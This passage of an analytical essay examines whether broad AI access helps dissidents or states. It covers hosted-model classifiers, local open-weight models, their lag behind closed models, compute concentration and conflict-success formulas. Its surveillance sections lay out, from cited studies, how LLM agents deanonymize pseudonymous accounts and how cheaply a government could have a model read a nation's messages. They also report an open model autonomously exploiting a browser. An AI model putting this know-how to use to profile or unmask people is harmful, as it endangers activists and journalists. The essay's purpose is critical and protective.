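In ordinary hosted use, the provider's computers must receive the user's words in readable form for the model to answer them. According to Anthropic's account of Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check conversations as they take place and block requests that look dangerous. When they block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model handles it instead. Anthropic also analyses past conversations for patterns of misuse. To do this, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, a change it admitted had real downsides with customers.

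Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It set them more cautiously for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added in June to satisfy the government raises even more false alarms, mostly in routine programming.

Engineers can train a classifier to recognise requests for help with breaking into a network. Its false alarms are a nuisance for programmers, but dissidents have more reason to worry that the same method works on other requests. With different examples, engineers could train a classifier to recognise requests for help with organising a strike, and users would have to rely on the provider's word that it had not done so.

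Large AI companies also hand over user data in response to some government demands, and publish transparency reports about those demands. The reports can help people spot a sudden rise in demands, but they can't include logs stolen by spies, and a low total doesn't help an activist whose account is included in it. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity creates another way for user information to be disclosed, without requiring a request about a named person. "Malicious" presumably means things like hacking, but a different government might interpret it more broadly.

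The June order also gave providers a reason to find out who their users are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers now need to consider controls on users' nationality. If Anthropic had already checked every user's passport, its American customers could have kept Fable 5, but Anthropic would also have held records linking users' private conversations to their names. A rule that restricts AI by nationality therefore either cuts off far more people than it covers, as this one did, or requires the provider to identify every user.

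### The case for local models

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, thinks hosted models are useless to the people who most need protection. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has to plan a protest overnight and has nobody to help her. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, her plans are stored on a company's computers, where a government can demand them and a spy or a disloyal employee can steal them. She may not be able to open an account, because the best closed models generally require a credit card from a bank that the company trusts, and billions of people do not have one. With a downloaded model, she can plan the protest on her own laptop.

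Gladstein also argues from experience. Over the past year the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. Activists have used such tools to build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. Gladstein says the activists' work increased "dramatically". He runs the programme and offers no comparison with activists who went without the assistants, but these examples do show people using AI against authoritarian governments, as premise 3 requires.

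Gladstein concedes that although anyone can run a small model on a phone, phone-sized models "aren't powerful enough to run the personal agents that activists need". An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as building a whole website, and small models drift off task along the way. He calls local AI the "holy grail" and says it is still at an early stage.

A model's parameters have to fit in the computer's memory. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model covered in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even if engineers compress each one to half a byte, Ergo needs about 550 gigabytes, many times what an ordinary laptop has. At the same compression, a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running one of that size, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop in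 November 2026. So the dissident can already run something better than a phone model, though nowhere near as good as the best open one.

A user can run a bigger model on rented computers than on her own, but the company that owns the rented computers may be able to read any plans she shares with the model, or a government may order it to. Publishing a model's weights lets people use it privately, but only if their own hardware can run it.

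Gladstein also claims that nobody can stop people from downloading a model. But a government that filters the internet can block the websites that offer models, and it may notice who tries to download one. People can still pass copies around on memory sticks. His story is weaker at the end, where the dissident "gets the word out before dawn". A local model keeps her planning private, but it does little to protect her announcement of the protest, which she sends over a network the government may be watching, to people whose phones it may have hacked.

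### How far open models trail

On 3 December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, estimated how far the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on a scale that combines many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, another open-weight model, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

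Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its release in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Open models have therefore kept up as closed models improved, but there is little sign in Raschka's figures that open models are about to overtake them.

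The lag has been longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry compared models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

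These numbers depend on the choice of tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was about level with a closed model from December 2025 overall, but with one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years, because every benchmark reflects when it was designed. A lag of roughly three to seven months is consistent with all of these comparisons.

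All of these figures use closed models that the public can pay to use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The figures therefore set no upper limit on how far ahead someone with an unpublished model could be, the case that worried Amodei.

How much a lag matters depends on how fast models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The ratio between the two is then

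2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

so when a closed model can manage twelve hours' work, an open one can manage about seven. That is a modest disadvantage. But suppose AI sped up its own development until the length doubled every month. The same lag of 4.4 months would then mean a ratio of 2^4.4, or about 21. Forethought's warning that a short delay could turn into an enormous difference is about this exponent, and nothing in today's lag rules it out.

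A lag of a few months hardly matters for work of a fixed difficulty. The newspaper with the leaked documents needs a model that can read and compare them, and once an open model can do that, the existence of a better one does not make the article worse. According to Mozilla, either kind of model will do for tasks shorter than about eight hours. Translation, legal letters, analysis of a public budget and the software on Gladstein's list are mostly within reach of a good open model, if the user has the hardware to run it.

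The lag between closed and open models matters when success depends on being ahead of an opponent. A security ministry that uses a closed model to find flaws in phones can exploit them for as long as open models cannot find them. AISI describes the same lag as a chance for defenders with the best closed models to repair systems before attackers get comparable open ones. Whether the lag helps attackers or defenders depends on who gets the closed model first and what they want to do with it.

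An older model is sometimes enough even in a contest of this kind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked the Firefox browser by working backwards from security fixes that the developers had published but that had not yet reached users. It broke into six recent versions without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 each, although the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. The published fixes made the flaws much easier to find. An activist whose browser updates late might therefore be in danger even from police whose AI is no better than hers.

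### The same model in unequal numbers

Suppose the lag disappeared and everyone had the same model. A ministry runs a million copies of it and a civic group runs ten.

The group wants to check 5,000 government contracts for signs of corruption, and one copy of the model needs ten minutes per contract. Ten copies finish in about three and a half days. The ministry could finish in ten minutes, but the delay doesn't matter to the group, which publishes the same findings on Friday instead of Monday.

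Now the ministry and the group both look for unknown flaws in a popular phone's software, the ministry to exploit them and the group to get them fixed. If each copy has a one in 100,000 chance per day of finding a flaw, the ministry finds ten a day on average, and the group finds one every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If a new version of the model makes each copy ten times better at this, the ministry finds a hundred a day and the group finds one about every 2.7 years. Both improve, but the ministry still finds flaws 100,000 times as fast as the group. Falling prices would have the same effect if both kept spending the same amount.

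The example understates the group's chances in two ways. The ministry's million copies would often find the same flaws, so its real lead would be smaller. Defenders can also pool their efforts, and one repair protects everyone with that phone. Ten thousand such groups would have 100,000 copies between them, and the phone's maker has reasons to help. But unlike the ministry, which needs only a budget, the defenders would have to organise this effort.

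If each copy occupies one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, the ministry would need about as much computing power to run a million copies as Meta's leading AI laboratory used at the end of 2025. One chip per copy is a crude assumption, since a large model is spread over several chips and serves many users at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that laboratory at the equivalent of 996,000 H100s, Anthropic at 1.19 million and OpenAI at 1.74 million, with wide margins of error. OpenAI used only about half of its computing power to serve models, and the rest for research and training. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which few ministries could afford.

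Epoch AI calculates from chip sales that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022. By location, 72% of that computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

So the ministry in the example is realistic for perhaps two countries, the United States and China. A ministry almost anywhere else would have to rent computing power from large foreign companies, which could refuse it just as they could refuse the civic group. The US and Chinese governments don't need to own the chips if they can buy time on them or give orders to their owners. Neither government needs to keep a model secret to have an advantage nobody else can match. Broad access to weights means that no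 one has exclusive use of a model's capabilities, but the number of copies each user can run remains as unequal as their computing power.

### Whether open models loosen the hold of large companies

This inequality is central to an older criticism of openness. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker accepted that open AI can make systems more transparent and easier to reuse and extend, but denied that it would by itself make the industry less concentrated. Building a large model and offering it to many people takes computing power, data, skilled labour and software tools, and a few companies own or shape most of these. A company that publishes a model still has the resources to build the next one. It can also benefit from publishing, because outsiders improve the model for free, engineers learn to work with the company's tools, and everyone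 who wants to run the model at scale needs to rent computers, often from one of the same few companies.

Developments since then mostly support them. The five largest owners' share of computing power has risen while open models have become much better. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) finds a similar strategy in China, where companies give away the weights and sell related products so that foreign customers come to depend on the supplier. Users of open-weight models also still have to trust whoever trained them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Without that information, someone who has the weights can test a model for a hidden loyalty but can't trace how it might have been introduced.

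Users also do not control whether there will be a next model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI as well as security and controllability. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims. If Beijing stopped the releases, users could keep the models they had already downloaded, but the lag would begin to grow, perhaps until Amazon or another American company released models to replace the Chinese ones.

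Defenders of openness can accept nearly all of this and still think open models are worth having. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence, which suggests that people can have partial independence before they have full independence. Mozilla gives three examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants where there is no signal. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. All three projects still need chips that someone else designed, but no company can withdraw their models or change the terms on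 which people use them.

Elizabeth Seger, lead author of *Democratising AI*, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026). Widder, West and Whittaker give good reasons to doubt that open models can do this alone. But their argument is about who leads and profits from the industry, and a company can dominate an industry without being able to impose its will on a particular customer. Whether it can depends on how hard it is for the customer to leave, as with the popular AI assistant that nine out of ten people use.

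Open weights make it easier to change providers. A newspaper that runs an open model on rented computers depends on the cloud company, but if the company closes its account, the newspaper can install the same model elsewhere within days and continue working on the leaked documents. Under hosted access, it would have to find another provider with a comparable model, and an order like the one of June 2026 could cover all of those providers. Being able to switch cloud companies helps less if they all answer to the government the newspaper is investigating. The newspaper then needs the machine in the office and a model small enough to run on it.

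## How AI lowers the cost of surveillance

When a newspaper investigates a government, the government may want to find out who leaked documents to the journalists. For most of history, this took a lot of human work, such as officers following the journalists and informants among their friends reporting on them. AI can now do much of this work. This makes premise 4 of the argument for broad access, that access does not strengthen the powerful more than it strengthens everyone else, especially doubtful for surveillance.

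### When surveillance needed people

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and between 170,000 and 190,000 informants in 1989, in a country of roughly 16 million. That is one employee for every 180 inhabitants, or about one person in sixty if informants are included. Even so, the Stasi could not watch everybody closely. It also depended on its employees and informants to keep reporting and to tell the truth.

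Following a single person was expensive too. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American federal agents would spend to track one suspect, assuming $50 an hour for each agent's pay and benefits. Following a car secretly takes about five agents in five cars, because the driver would soon notice or lose a single car. With a GPS tracker, two agents spend an hour fitting the device and an hour removing it, and the only other cost is a monthly fee of about $40. If the phone company supplies the location, agents can track the suspect from the office.

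| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| Five agents on foot | $168,000 | $250 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location from the phone company | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

The 28 days come from *United States v. Jones*, a case the US Supreme Court decided in 2012, in which the police had tracked a man's car for that long. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani wanted judges to replace the lost practical protection with a legal one whenever a new method cut the cost of tracking at least tenfold.

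Their estimates leave out equipment and, more importantly for AI, the time it takes to review the data. Suppose an analyst needs one eight-hour day to work out from a month of someone's movements whom he met and why. At $50 an hour, that costs $400, more than ten times what the cheapest phone company charged for the data. Doing this for a million people would take a million working days. So by 2014 the police could collect location data very cheaply, but they still needed people to make sense of it.

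In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, Nazzaro interviews Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, who makes the same point about government data in general. He says the limit used to be on collecting data and is now on analysing it. AI relaxes the limit on analysis.

### What AI can do with the data

Picking a person out of a crowd used to require somebody who knew their face. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live facial-recognition system that London's police use, with a watchlist of 10,000 people. At the recommended setting, the system recognised 89% of the people on the list who walked past the camera, and it raised a false alarm for about one in 6,000 of the others. Software can also recognise voices, so it may identify a caller even on a borrowed phone, though its accuracy varies greatly with the length and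 quality of the recording.

Once the police have a name, they can look for other records about the same person. American immigration officers, Nazzaro reports, now receive data from the tax authority, the Medicaid health programme and the agency that screens air passengers. Ordinary database software can join two records that share a name and a date of birth. AI is more useful when the records have no such details in common. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested AI agents on film ratings that Netflix had published without its customers' names. In the test with the least information about each customer, the agents worked out 79.2% of the identities, compared with 56.0% for an older statistical method. In their other tests, agents linked records to particular people during harmless tasks, without being asked to.

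Language models can also infer traits that people never state. Someone who complains about a tram line and mentions an exam has probably revealed her city and approximate age. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites a system called AutoProfiler, which extracted personal attributes from the posts of pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. An advertiser might want to know a person's age or income, but a security ministry may care more about religion, ethnic group and political views. Once it can sort people by these traits, it can put a whole group under suspicion.

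The last step is to choose whom to investigate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems that governments already use, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. The Chinese platform combines records about the people of Xinjiang and flags some of them for police to investigate. Some of the features that make such systems dangerous appeared in both democracies and autocracies, including operators' failure to follow the rules for human oversight.

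It is hard to say how accurately any system chooses suspects. Someone can check whether a camera has recognised the wrong man, but if software predicts that a student will organise a protest and the police detain her, nobody will find out whether she would have done it.

### Identifying anonymous accounts

A dissident who writes under a false name has mostly been safe because identifying her would take an investigator hours, and the police had more important targets. To measure how far language models have changed this, Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a description of each user based on what remained. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave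 no answer for the rest.

Each of the agent's attempts cost between $1 and $4. A human investigator who needed four hours would cost $200, at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani assumed. The agent used the kind of clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, so the main change is that investigations are cheaper. At $2 an account instead of $200, a government could try to investigate every anonymous account rather than only those that annoy it most.

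The 67% figure is too high for people who are trying to hide, because users who link to their LinkedIn page are not very worried about anonymity. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such accounts are much easier to identify than most. They also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists about AI, which Anthropic had published. It seems to have identified nine of the scientists, although the researchers could not be certain of every match.

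People who have written more are much easier to identify. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit film fan's activity into two artificial accounts and tried to match them again. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, their system matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both accounts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A careful activist who opens a new account and writes little is therefore much safer than one who has posted for years. But people who posted freely when identification was expensive can't rely on deleting those posts, since others may have copied them.

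Matching a person's accounts across sites gets harder as the number of candidates grows, but only gradually. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, with 90% of matches correct, the share they found fell from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 55.2% among 89,000. If the decline continued at the same pace, they would still find about 27% among 100 million. This is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates more than a thousand times beyond the data, but it offers no reason to think that a large population protects anyone.

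One defence is to have a language model rewrite a post to remove clues to the writer's identity, but *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that researchers had tested such defences only against models working alone, without web search. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies could prevent misuse by refusing to identify people, because each part of the job looks like an ordinary request to summarise or compare texts. They also think that anyone with moderate resources could do what they did, including stalkers and criminals as well as governments.

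### The cost of reading a nation's messages

Suppose a country has 50 million people, each of whom sends 100 messages a day, and an average message is 50 tokens long. The government wants to read them all:

50 million × 100 × 50 = 250 billion tokens a day

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, a small model for routine work. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives its price as 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written. If 50 million people each produced 5,000 tokens of messages a day, reading them all would cost $25,000 a day. If the model also wrote a 50-token note about each person every evening, that would add $1,250 a day, bringing the total to a little under $10 million a year.

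OpenAI might notice such a customer and refuse to serve it, but a government could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives a rough idea of the cost by comparing what five companies charge to run a small open-weight model from Nvidia. For comparison, Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists the standard rates for two of the most capable models available.

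| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost of reading everything for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | $0.02 to $0.07 | $5,000 to $17,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $25,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $750,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $1 million |

Human readers could not do this. A person who reads 3,000 messages in an eight-hour day has less than ten seconds for each. At that rate, reading the country's five billion daily messages would take about 1.7 million people, working every day of the year. That is six times the staff of a Stasi of the same size relative to population, which would have about 280,000 employees in a country of 50 million. If each reader earned $10,000 a year, their wages would total $17 billion a year, well over a thousand times the cost of GPT-6 Luna.

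The computing power would not be hard to find either. The whole country's messages come to about 0.6% of what Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, was already processing each day in August 2026.

A cheap model will misinterpret slang, irony and private jokes, and people who expect the government to read their messages will write in ways meant to confuse the model. But the government could send 1% of the messages to Gemini 4 Carbon for closer analysis, which would add only $10,000 a day. Having the model reason before answering would cost more, because providers charge for the text it generates while doing so. Processing photographs and recorded speech would also add to the cost. Even with these additions, the total would be far below the cost of human readers.

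AI prices are also falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, calculates the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests at different dates. The price fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. The decline was 75-fold per year when a level of performance was new and slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later. At the average rate, the cost of reading everything with a model as good as Gemini 4 Carbon would fall from $1 million a day to about $77,000 a day after one year.

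That forecast could easily be wrong. The tests covered mathematics, science and games such as chess, and nobody knows whether the price of interpreting everyday conversation falls as quickly. Investors may also be subsidising prices while AI companies compete for customers. But almost any government can already afford the $10 million a year needed to have software read every message it can obtain, so the conclusion hardly depends on further price cuts.

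### False alarms

Reading everything is only useful if the software can pick out the right people. Suppose that 1,000 of the 50 million are organising against the government, and that the software is 99% accurate both ways, meaning that it flags 99% of the organisers and clears 99% of everybody else. It then flags 990 organisers. It also flags 1% of the other 49,999,000 people, which is about 500,000. The share of flags that are right is

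990 ÷ (990 + 499,990) ≈ 0.2%

or about one in 500. The software is very accurate, but organisers are so rare that the mistakes swamp them. For even half of the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 50,000. The facial-recognition system in London raised a false alarm for one in 6,000, and its task was easier. A face belongs to somebody on the list or it does not, whereas people can disagree about whether a message like "see you all on Saturday" is suspicious.

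AI also makes it cheaper to check the flags. If checking each flagged person cost $1 to $4, as in the experiments of Lermen and colleagues, the government could re-examine all 500,000 for between $500,000 and $2 million. Suppose this second check is also 99% accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first check's. About 980 organisers and 5,000 innocent people would still be flagged, so about one in six of them would be an organiser. In practice the mistakes would overlap. An organiser's sister, or a reporter who covers protests, would look suspicious in her messages, her movements and her list of contacts, so a second and third check would clear far fewer people than if the mistakes were independent.

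Another way to reduce false alarms is to flag only the most obvious cases. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find at least 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers right. Applied to the 1,000 organisers, that would mean catching 90 and accusing ten innocent people. However, this requires a false-alarm rate of about one in five million, and their test included only 5,000 accounts without a match, too few to establish a rate that low. If the result holds up, it would suit a government that wants to remove a few leaders and does not mind missing most of the organisers.

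Half a million false alarms are a serious problem for a state that must answer to courts. A judge who demands reasonable grounds for a search should not accept a flag that is wrong 499 times out of 500. If the police arrested people on such flags anyway, almost all the arrests would be mistaken, and the police would face lawsuits and angry voters. They need other evidence about each person, and gathering it takes much of the labour that the software was supposed to save. People have less protection when the police use a flag only to decide whom to watch more closely, because that decision may never come before a judge.

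A state that only wants to intimidate people doesn't need to be right about each of them. It can warn all 500,000 people the system flags, cancel their passports or speak to their employers. An organiser is still 99 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else, so people have good reason to stay away from politics, even though the system often punishes those who stayed away. People it wrongly accuses, and their friends, will probably be more careful in future.

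A surveillance state may need little proof to detain people, as Xinjiang shows. According to a government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and detained 706 on criminal grounds. Only those 706 entered a legal process that requires proof, at least on paper.

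Errors still harm a state that rules by intimidation, because they waste police time and harsh treatment can turn loyal people into opponents. A ruler who depends on engineers and army officers would not want to send 1% of them to a camp by mistake. But he can limit the harm by demanding more evidence against useful people than against a minority he distrusts. Citizens in a country with working courts can insist on the higher standard of evidence for everyone.

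### What AI does not supply

Every calculation so far assumes that the government has the data. AI can read only messages that someone has intercepted and recognise only faces that a camera has recorded. The Stasi's informants could report what somebody said at the dinner table, but software can do that only if a device in the room is recording. Governments have to buy and maintain street cameras, whereas most people have bought the most useful sensor, a smartphone, themselves and carry it with them.

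Governments cannot always get the data on a phone. Many messaging apps encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, so the company that runs the app cannot hand over readable copies. The government then has to break into one of the phones or force the company to change the app. If it fails, it has no readable messages for AI to analyse, however little it costs to process 250 billion tokens. It may still learn who wrote to whom and when, which can be enough to identify a group's central members.

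Legal access to data differs greatly between countries. A one-party state can order its phone companies to hand over all their data. In the United States, the police need a warrant for much of the data they might want, but the government can also buy location and purchase histories from data brokers. Nazzaro reports that Customs and Border Protection has bought data from the online advertising industry. Experts disagree about how much surveillance American law still prevents. The Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over mass surveillance, but Owen Daniels of Georgetown University thought legal restrictions made it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for that purpose. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Nazzaro that profiling millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be impractical and is now trivial, and that the law has not caught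 up.

Finally, somebody has to act on the results. If two officers spend an hour with each of the 500,000 people on the list, that takes a million hours of work, or about 600 officers for a year, which a country of 50 million could manage. Imprisoning the same people would take more guards and buildings than most states have. Other punishments need hardly anyone, because a computer can freeze a bank account or block the sale of a train ticket as soon as a name appears on the list. So AI and ordinary computer systems can already watch people and apply mild punishments with very little human help, while mass arrests still require thousands of officers who might refuse.

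## The argument that equal access helps the watchers more

A citizen and a security ministry pay the same price to use GPT-6 Luna, but only the ministry has a whole country's messages for the model to read and police officers to send to anyone it picks out. The ministry therefore gets far more out of the same access, contrary to premise 4 of the argument for broad access.

Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with cars and roads. Applied to AI, the idea gives an argument in four steps:

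1. AI is worth more to someone who also has data, sensors, legal powers and force to use with it.
2. States and large firms have much more of these than anyone else.
3. Giving everyone the same model therefore strengthens states and large firms by more than it strengthens everyone else.
4. So states and large firms become more likely to get their way.

Tim Scott's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) applies this reasoning to open weights. Scott grants that individuals can run smaller models, but says that corporations and government agencies have the data centres, private datasets, official records and specialists to adapt a model and connect it to their other systems. He concludes that a model that supports independent research can also help institutions monitor people, classify them and control their access to services. He does not prefer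 closed models, because their operators can watch users and cut them off. He objects that neither kind gives workers or the public any say over the data and infrastructure.

Suppose a warehouse company and its staff use the same open model. The company gives it three years of shift records, door-badge logs and messages from work accounts, and asks who is probably organising a union. The staff can give it their contracts and whatever they remember. They will get good advice on labour law, but the company may find the organisers first and dismiss them.

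The surveillance systems that Sania and colleagues compared support the first two steps. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera as a way for passengers to pay with their faces. Sfera also draws on passport records and other government databases, and by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters reported that police arrested them shortly before big public holidays, when they had not yet planned any protest. In Xinjiang, cameras with advanced software collect the data, but simple rules determine whom to detain. Sania and colleagues conclude that such abuses do not depend on highly capable models. This confirms how much data and police powers matter, but it raises a doubt about the third step. If simple software is enough for a police state, a better model may not add much to its power.

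### Ratios and differences

Even if AI adds more to the state's strength than to its opponents', the state does not necessarily become more likely to win, because that depends on how strength turns into success. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two formulas for this relationship, meant to cover wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns.

In one formula, success depends on the ratio of the two sides' strengths. If the state has strength *S* and the opposition has strength *O*, then

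state's chance = *S*^*m* ÷ (*S*^*m* + *O*^*m*)

where *m* sets how much an advantage in strength counts. Take *m* = 1, a state with strength 100 and an opposition with strength 10. The state's chance is 100 ÷ 110, or 91%. If AI doubles both strengths, the chance is 200 ÷ 220, which is still 91%. The doubling cancels out whatever the value of *m*.

In the other formula, success depends on the difference between the strengths:

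state's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*k* × (*S* − *O*)))

With *k* = 0.01, the state's lead of 90 gives it a 71% chance. When AI doubles both strengths, the lead grows to 180 and the chance rises to 86%. The value of *k* is arbitrary, but doubling both strengths helps the stronger side for any positive *k*.

So the word "more" in the third step is ambiguous. Under the difference rule, AI helps the state if it adds more strength to the state than to the opposition. Under the ratio rule, with starting strengths of 100 and 10, it must add more than ten times as much to the state as to the opposition. Scott gives good reasons to think that large institutions gain more from a model than individuals do, but he does not show that they gain more in proportion to what they already had. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this.

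Some contests follow the ratio rule. If government accounts publish ten posts for every one from the opposition, 91% of the posts that someone reads at random will come from the government, and that share won't change if AI doubles the output of both. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviews Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two political scientists who study Chinese censorship. Pan notes that people's attention remains limited however much information AI produces.

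Hirshleifer thought the ratio rule suits fights on an open field, with full information and weapons that never lose their effect, while the difference rule suits contests in which the weaker side has refuges, information is imperfect, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Dissidents depend on refuges, such as a crowd of strangers or a flat without microphones, so the difference rule seems closer to their situation. Under that rule, equal improvements favour the state.

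However, surveillance also destroys refuges, which pushes the contest towards the ratio rule. Under that rule, the state gains nothing from equal improvements, but an opposition with no strength has no chance. Under the difference rule, that opposition would have a 27% chance against a state with strength 100. That is much too high a chance of overthrowing a government, though perhaps not of keeping a small newspaper alive. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya derive the family of formulas that includes the ratio rule in four different ways, but somebody would still have to check the assumptions behind any such formula against real conflicts between police and dissidents.

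### When AI replaces missing staff

It may also be wrong to assume that AI would double the strength of both sides. Roberts suggests that AI could do some of the work of civil society in China, where the authorities have crushed most independent organisations over the past 15 to 20 years. AI agents could search government documents for evidence to use in court against a local authority, and nobody would have to hold a meeting that the police could break up. Some of this would be sousveillance, the watching of officials by ordinary people. Gladstein's account of activists whose output rose dramatically fits the same pattern.

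The state already has staff for such work, so AI may add proportionally less to its strength. Pan points out that China had cameras everywhere and mass surveillance before generative AI existed. Suppose AI raises the opposition's strength from 10 to 40 and the state's from 100 to 150. Under the ratio rule, the state's chance falls from 91% to 79%, and the opposition's more than doubles. Under the difference rule, the state's chance still rises, because its lead grows from 90 to 110.

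| | State's strength | Opposition's strength | State's chance (ratio) | State's chance (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 100 | 10 | 91% | 71% |
| AI doubles both | 200 | 20 | 91% | 86% |
| AI mainly replaces missing staff | 150 | 40 | 79% | 75% |
| Only the state has AI, which doubles its strength | 200 | 10 | 95% | 87% |

The argument that AI helps the opposition by replacing missing staff depends on the opposition being shorter of staff than the state. That is plausible for legal complaints, translation and budget analysis, but much less so for surveillance, because no state has ever had enough people to read everyone's messages. A ministry with billions of unread messages has far more work for AI to do than a civic group with 5,000 contracts to check. So AI may strengthen the opposition's lawyers more than the government's, while also strengthening the secret police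 more than the people they are looking for.

The last row of the table matters for policy because a powerful state will probably have AI whether or not the public gets it. The complementarity argument instead compares a world where everyone has AI with one where nobody does. If only the state has AI, its chance is 95% under the ratio rule and 87% under the difference rule. Giving the opposition the same model lowers these to 91% and 86%. Access therefore helps the opposition under both rules, though by barely one percentage point under the difference rule. Someone can accept the complementarity argument and still support broad access, as long as they expect it to help only a little.

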